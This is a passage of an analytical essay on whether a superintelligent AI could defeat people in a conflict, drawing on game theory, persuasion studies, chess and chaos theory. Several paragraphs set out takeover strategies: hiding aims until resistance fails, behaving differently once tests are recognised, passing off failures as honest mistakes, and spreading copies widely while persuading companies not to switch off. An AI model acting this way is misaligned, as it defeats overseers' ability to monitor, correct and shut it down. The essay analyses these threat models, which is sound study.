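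### Hiding, randomising and being persuaded

A guard who picks a site by feel will probably fall into habits, but people can learn to avoid them. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Allen Neuringer gave students feedback on how random their choices between two digits were, and they learned to produce sequences that passed several statistical tests. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football, where the kicker and goalkeeper each choose a side much as the thief and the guard choose a site. The kickers scored about equally often on either side, and their earlier choices did not help predict the next one.

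The guard doesn't need such practice, because he can draw a card. However intelligent the thief is, he can't work out the order of a well-shuffled pack by studying the guard's character. So the claim that people can't randomise well enough is false for choices like this one.

Superior intelligence could more plausibly close the gap when the opponent is a large organisation. An army can randomise its patrol routes, but its bases take years to build and everyone can see where they are. Many responses are also too valuable to randomise, such as calling the fire brigade when a building is on fire. A guard who randomises by drawing a card still has to keep the card secret. An AI that was good at breaking into computer systems might not need to predict the card if it could see it through a security camera.

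A clever attacker might also try to change the guard's mind. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, noting that people are far more intelligent than dogs but still struggle to talk one into giving up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more narrowly that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest.

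Since then, AI systems have become more persuasive than experts. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters, even when the debaters chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000. They were also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Language models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026).

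The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, rather than from exploiting some weakness in the human mind. In Hackenburg's study, experts who had been coached tied with an AI that was limited to human speed and message length.

These results count against Barak and Edelman's scepticism, because people are much easier to reason with than dogs. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since giving to a charity isn't clearly against the giver's interest.

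A known enemy would have more trouble persuading people, because people can refuse to listen to it. The theory of cheap talk implies that a guard has little reason to believe a message he knows is from the thief. An AI would be more persuasive if people already trusted it, perhaps because it had given them good advice for years.

### What better prediction is worth

If the guard chooses between his two sites by drawing from his eight cards, no thief can expect more than 37.5 per raid, however well the thief predicts. If the guard alternates between the sites instead, a thief who notices can raid the empty one every night, taking 60 and 100 in turn for an average of 80.

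Most people fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the guard chooses by feel and is at A 62.5% of the time overall, as he should be. A good predictor can tell from his recent choices that the chance of finding him at A is 52.5% on half of the nights and 72.5% on the other half. The thief raids A on the first kind of night, for an expected gain of 47.5, and B on the second, for 43.5. He averages 45.5, only 8 more than he would get against the cards.

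The table compares this with other advantages the thief might have.

| The thief's advantage | What the guard does | Average gain per raid |
|---|---|---|
| None that helps | Draws a card | 37.5 |
| Predicts the guard's habits imperfectly | Chooses by feel | 45.5 |
| Sees where the guard is standing | Knows this and stays at A | 60 |
| Secretly sees the card | Draws a card | 75 |
| Predicts the guard perfectly | Alternates between sites | 80 |
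| Knows of a loading bay worth 80 | Draws a card and has forgotten the bay | 80 |

The thief can get the 60 in the third row through speed alone. If he can reach either site after the guard has settled at one, and finish before the guard can move, he doesn't need to predict where the guard will go. A machine that acts much faster than people would often have this advantage.

The last row shows the main weakness in any bound of this kind. The thief gains more from knowing about the forgotten loading bay than from secretly seeing every card. The guarantee of 37.5 covers only the sites on the guard's list, and a more intelligent attacker should be good at finding sites that nobody listed.

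The attacker's chance of success depends on how well the defenders have searched. Suppose a site has 20 hidden weaknesses, the defenders have a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If their searches are independent, there is a 64% chance that the attacker finds at least one weakness the defenders missed. If the defenders also have good AI tools that raise their repair rate to 99%, the attacker's chance falls to 10%. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with its own long-term plans and people who have AI tools. They suggest, for example, that such tools could greatly increase the amount of software that people can prove secure.

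The guard can also learn from a raid on the loading bay by adding the bay to his list. He can then hold his average loss to about 51, so a new trick yields the full 80 only until he discovers it. But learning helps him little if he can't recover from the first loss.

### Foreseeing the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a conflict with a superhuman AI would be of that kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they don't claim to know how the AI would win. But according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider it an "easy call" that people who built such a machine would lose control of it by default.

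A beginner can be almost certain that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player, but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any person has reached. With a gap that large, the weaker player should score only about one point in every hundred games.

Stockfish doesn't have to forecast its opponent's moves either. It looks for moves that work well against any reply, so an opponent gains nothing by playing erratically. It also doesn't need to be better than its opponent at everything. *Generalisation isn’t actually that important* describes positions in which people can see a solution many moves deep that computers miss, and argues that an AI could likewise have gaps in its abilities and still win a fight for control of the future.

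Bostrom suggested that a machine that expected resistance might prepare covertly, hiding its aims and abilities until resistance could no longer succeed. In chess, by contrast, both sides know from the first move that they are playing. People can adapt only to what they notice, so an AI that chose when the conflict became visible might face very little adaptation.

This is a good argument against relying on human unpredictability for protection. But we can predict that Stockfish will win because it has played a huge number of games, and we have no such record of conflicts between people and superhuman machines. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

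The starting position matters too. Strong chess players often give weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, recalls that childhood games against a much stronger father became fun again once the father started without a queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* applies this to AlphaZero, a chess program that could probably beat all the world's grandmasters working together, and predicts that losing a queen would cancel its advantage.

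That estimate may be too low for a program that models how its opponents play. Ordinary engines are designed to expect good replies, so when they are behind they don't search for traps that a person would fall into. Developers have since trained a version of the open-source engine Leela to play without its queen, and it regularly beats strong players in fast games. Modelling human mistakes can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, though it works best when people have little time to think.

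An AI in conflict with people would probably start at a large material disadvantage, because people control the power stations, the factories and the armed forces. Nobody knows how much of this disadvantage a given amount of intelligence could overcome. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book considers technologies that an advanced AI might develop. A new weapon could make the starting position matter much less, but whether an AI could develop one without people noticing depends on laboratories and factories as much as on intelligence.

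### Chaos and long plans

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some limits on prediction apply to any intelligence. They consider a machine that has unlimited memory and computing power but must obey the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurements, and in a chaotic system even an error the size of an atom grows until it affects visible events.

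Suppose each bounce of a pinball multiplies an error in its position by five. An error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, will grow to more than a centimetre after twelve bounces. No machine, however intelligent, could predict the thirteenth bounce. People are affected by many chaotic processes, including the weather, so some of their behaviour must be unpredictable in the same way.

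This refutes the idea that a superintelligence could foresee everything, but it doesn't show that people would be safe from one. A good pinball player can't predict twelve bounces either, but keeps the ball in play by reacting to each one. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a capable machine would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

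Barak and Edelman's argument is more relevant to strategy because it concerns the value of planning further ahead. They say that complex methods beat simple ones over short periods, but that the advantage shrinks as the period grows, until even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and replies might be brilliant in chess, but in the real world an unforeseen event would probably disrupt it.

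Barak and Edelman argue that raw intelligence is not the key to long-term strategy, citing data on Swedish men who took an intelligence test when they entered the army. The heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If raw intelligence were the key, they argue, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%. But the data are weak evidence about an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than any candidate, because the differences between people are small compared with the gap between people and such an AI. Companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as getting on with colleagues.

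Correcting mistakes quickly can make up for many failed predictions. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each works as expected 90% of the time. If a single failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. If the planner notices each failure and can try that step once more, the plan succeeds 82% of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better.

An opponent makes second attempts harder. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the other side, and the other side then stops the plan, the chance of success drops from 82% to 32%. Bostrom's covert machine would face this problem at every step, while a machine that people already trusted could pass off its failures as honest mistakes. So quick correction is often a good substitute for prediction, but it works less well when a plan has to stay secret.

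### How far real conflicts resemble games

Programs learn games under unusually favourable conditions. Barak and Edelman point out that chess has few legal moves and that a program can return to any position and try a different move. They also argue that learning by trial and error becomes much harder when the reward comes only after a long series of actions. For example, if each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 6 in 1,000 attempts will get through 100 actions and earn a reward.

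Some AI systems have learned to plan over longer periods since Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022. A machine could also practise parts of a conflict separately. It might learn to negotiate from millions of conversations and to break into computers from millions of attempts, but it couldn't practise the whole conflict with the same governments, companies and people responding for the first time.

Success in games also gives less assurance than it seems. Ataraxos beat the best Stratego player while using a fixed strategy, but KataGo, which is far better at Go than any person, kept losing to programs that were weak players overall. So an AI could be much better than people at conflict in general and still lose to a particular response it had never faced. People would have to find that response in time, however, and finding the one that beats KataGo took a great deal of computing.

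It is also uncertain whether people with AI tools could compete successfully against an AI with long-term plans. Barak and Edelman expect that they could. In chess, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But as Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote, there seems to have been no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. The same could happen to human strategists if strategy is like chess, though they may stay useful for longer if it depends more on knowing what people want and whom they trust.

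### What each side can rehearse and change

An AI can make copies of itself and have them play the guard and the thief millions of times, but it can't copy the people it would face. The digital copies researchers have made of real people poorly capture how one person differs from another. An AI that rehearsed against them could find many plans that work on the copies but fail on the real people, and it would learn which ones fail only by trying them on the real people.

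An AI's developers can rehearse more effectively than the AI can. They can run the same model thousands of times, erase its memory between runs and examine its internal workings, none of which the AI can do to them. But if the model recognises the tests, they may learn only how it behaves under observation.

People can also change the game during play. The guard can move the goods, change the locks or call the police, and the owners of a data centre can cut off its power. How well this works depends on how many people have to act. If any one of ten overseers can stop a system, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that something is wrong, there is an 89% chance that at least one will stop it. But if ten companies are running copies and each has a 90% chance of switching off, there is a 35% chance that every copy stops. An AI that expected this would have a reason to spread its copies widely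 before anyone became suspicious, and to persuade some of the companies that the others were overreacting.

The people in charge would have to predict an opponent more intelligent than they are. Red teams already find it hard to think like an enemy of ordinary intelligence, and they can't list moves that only a cleverer player would see. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, but it solved one within months.
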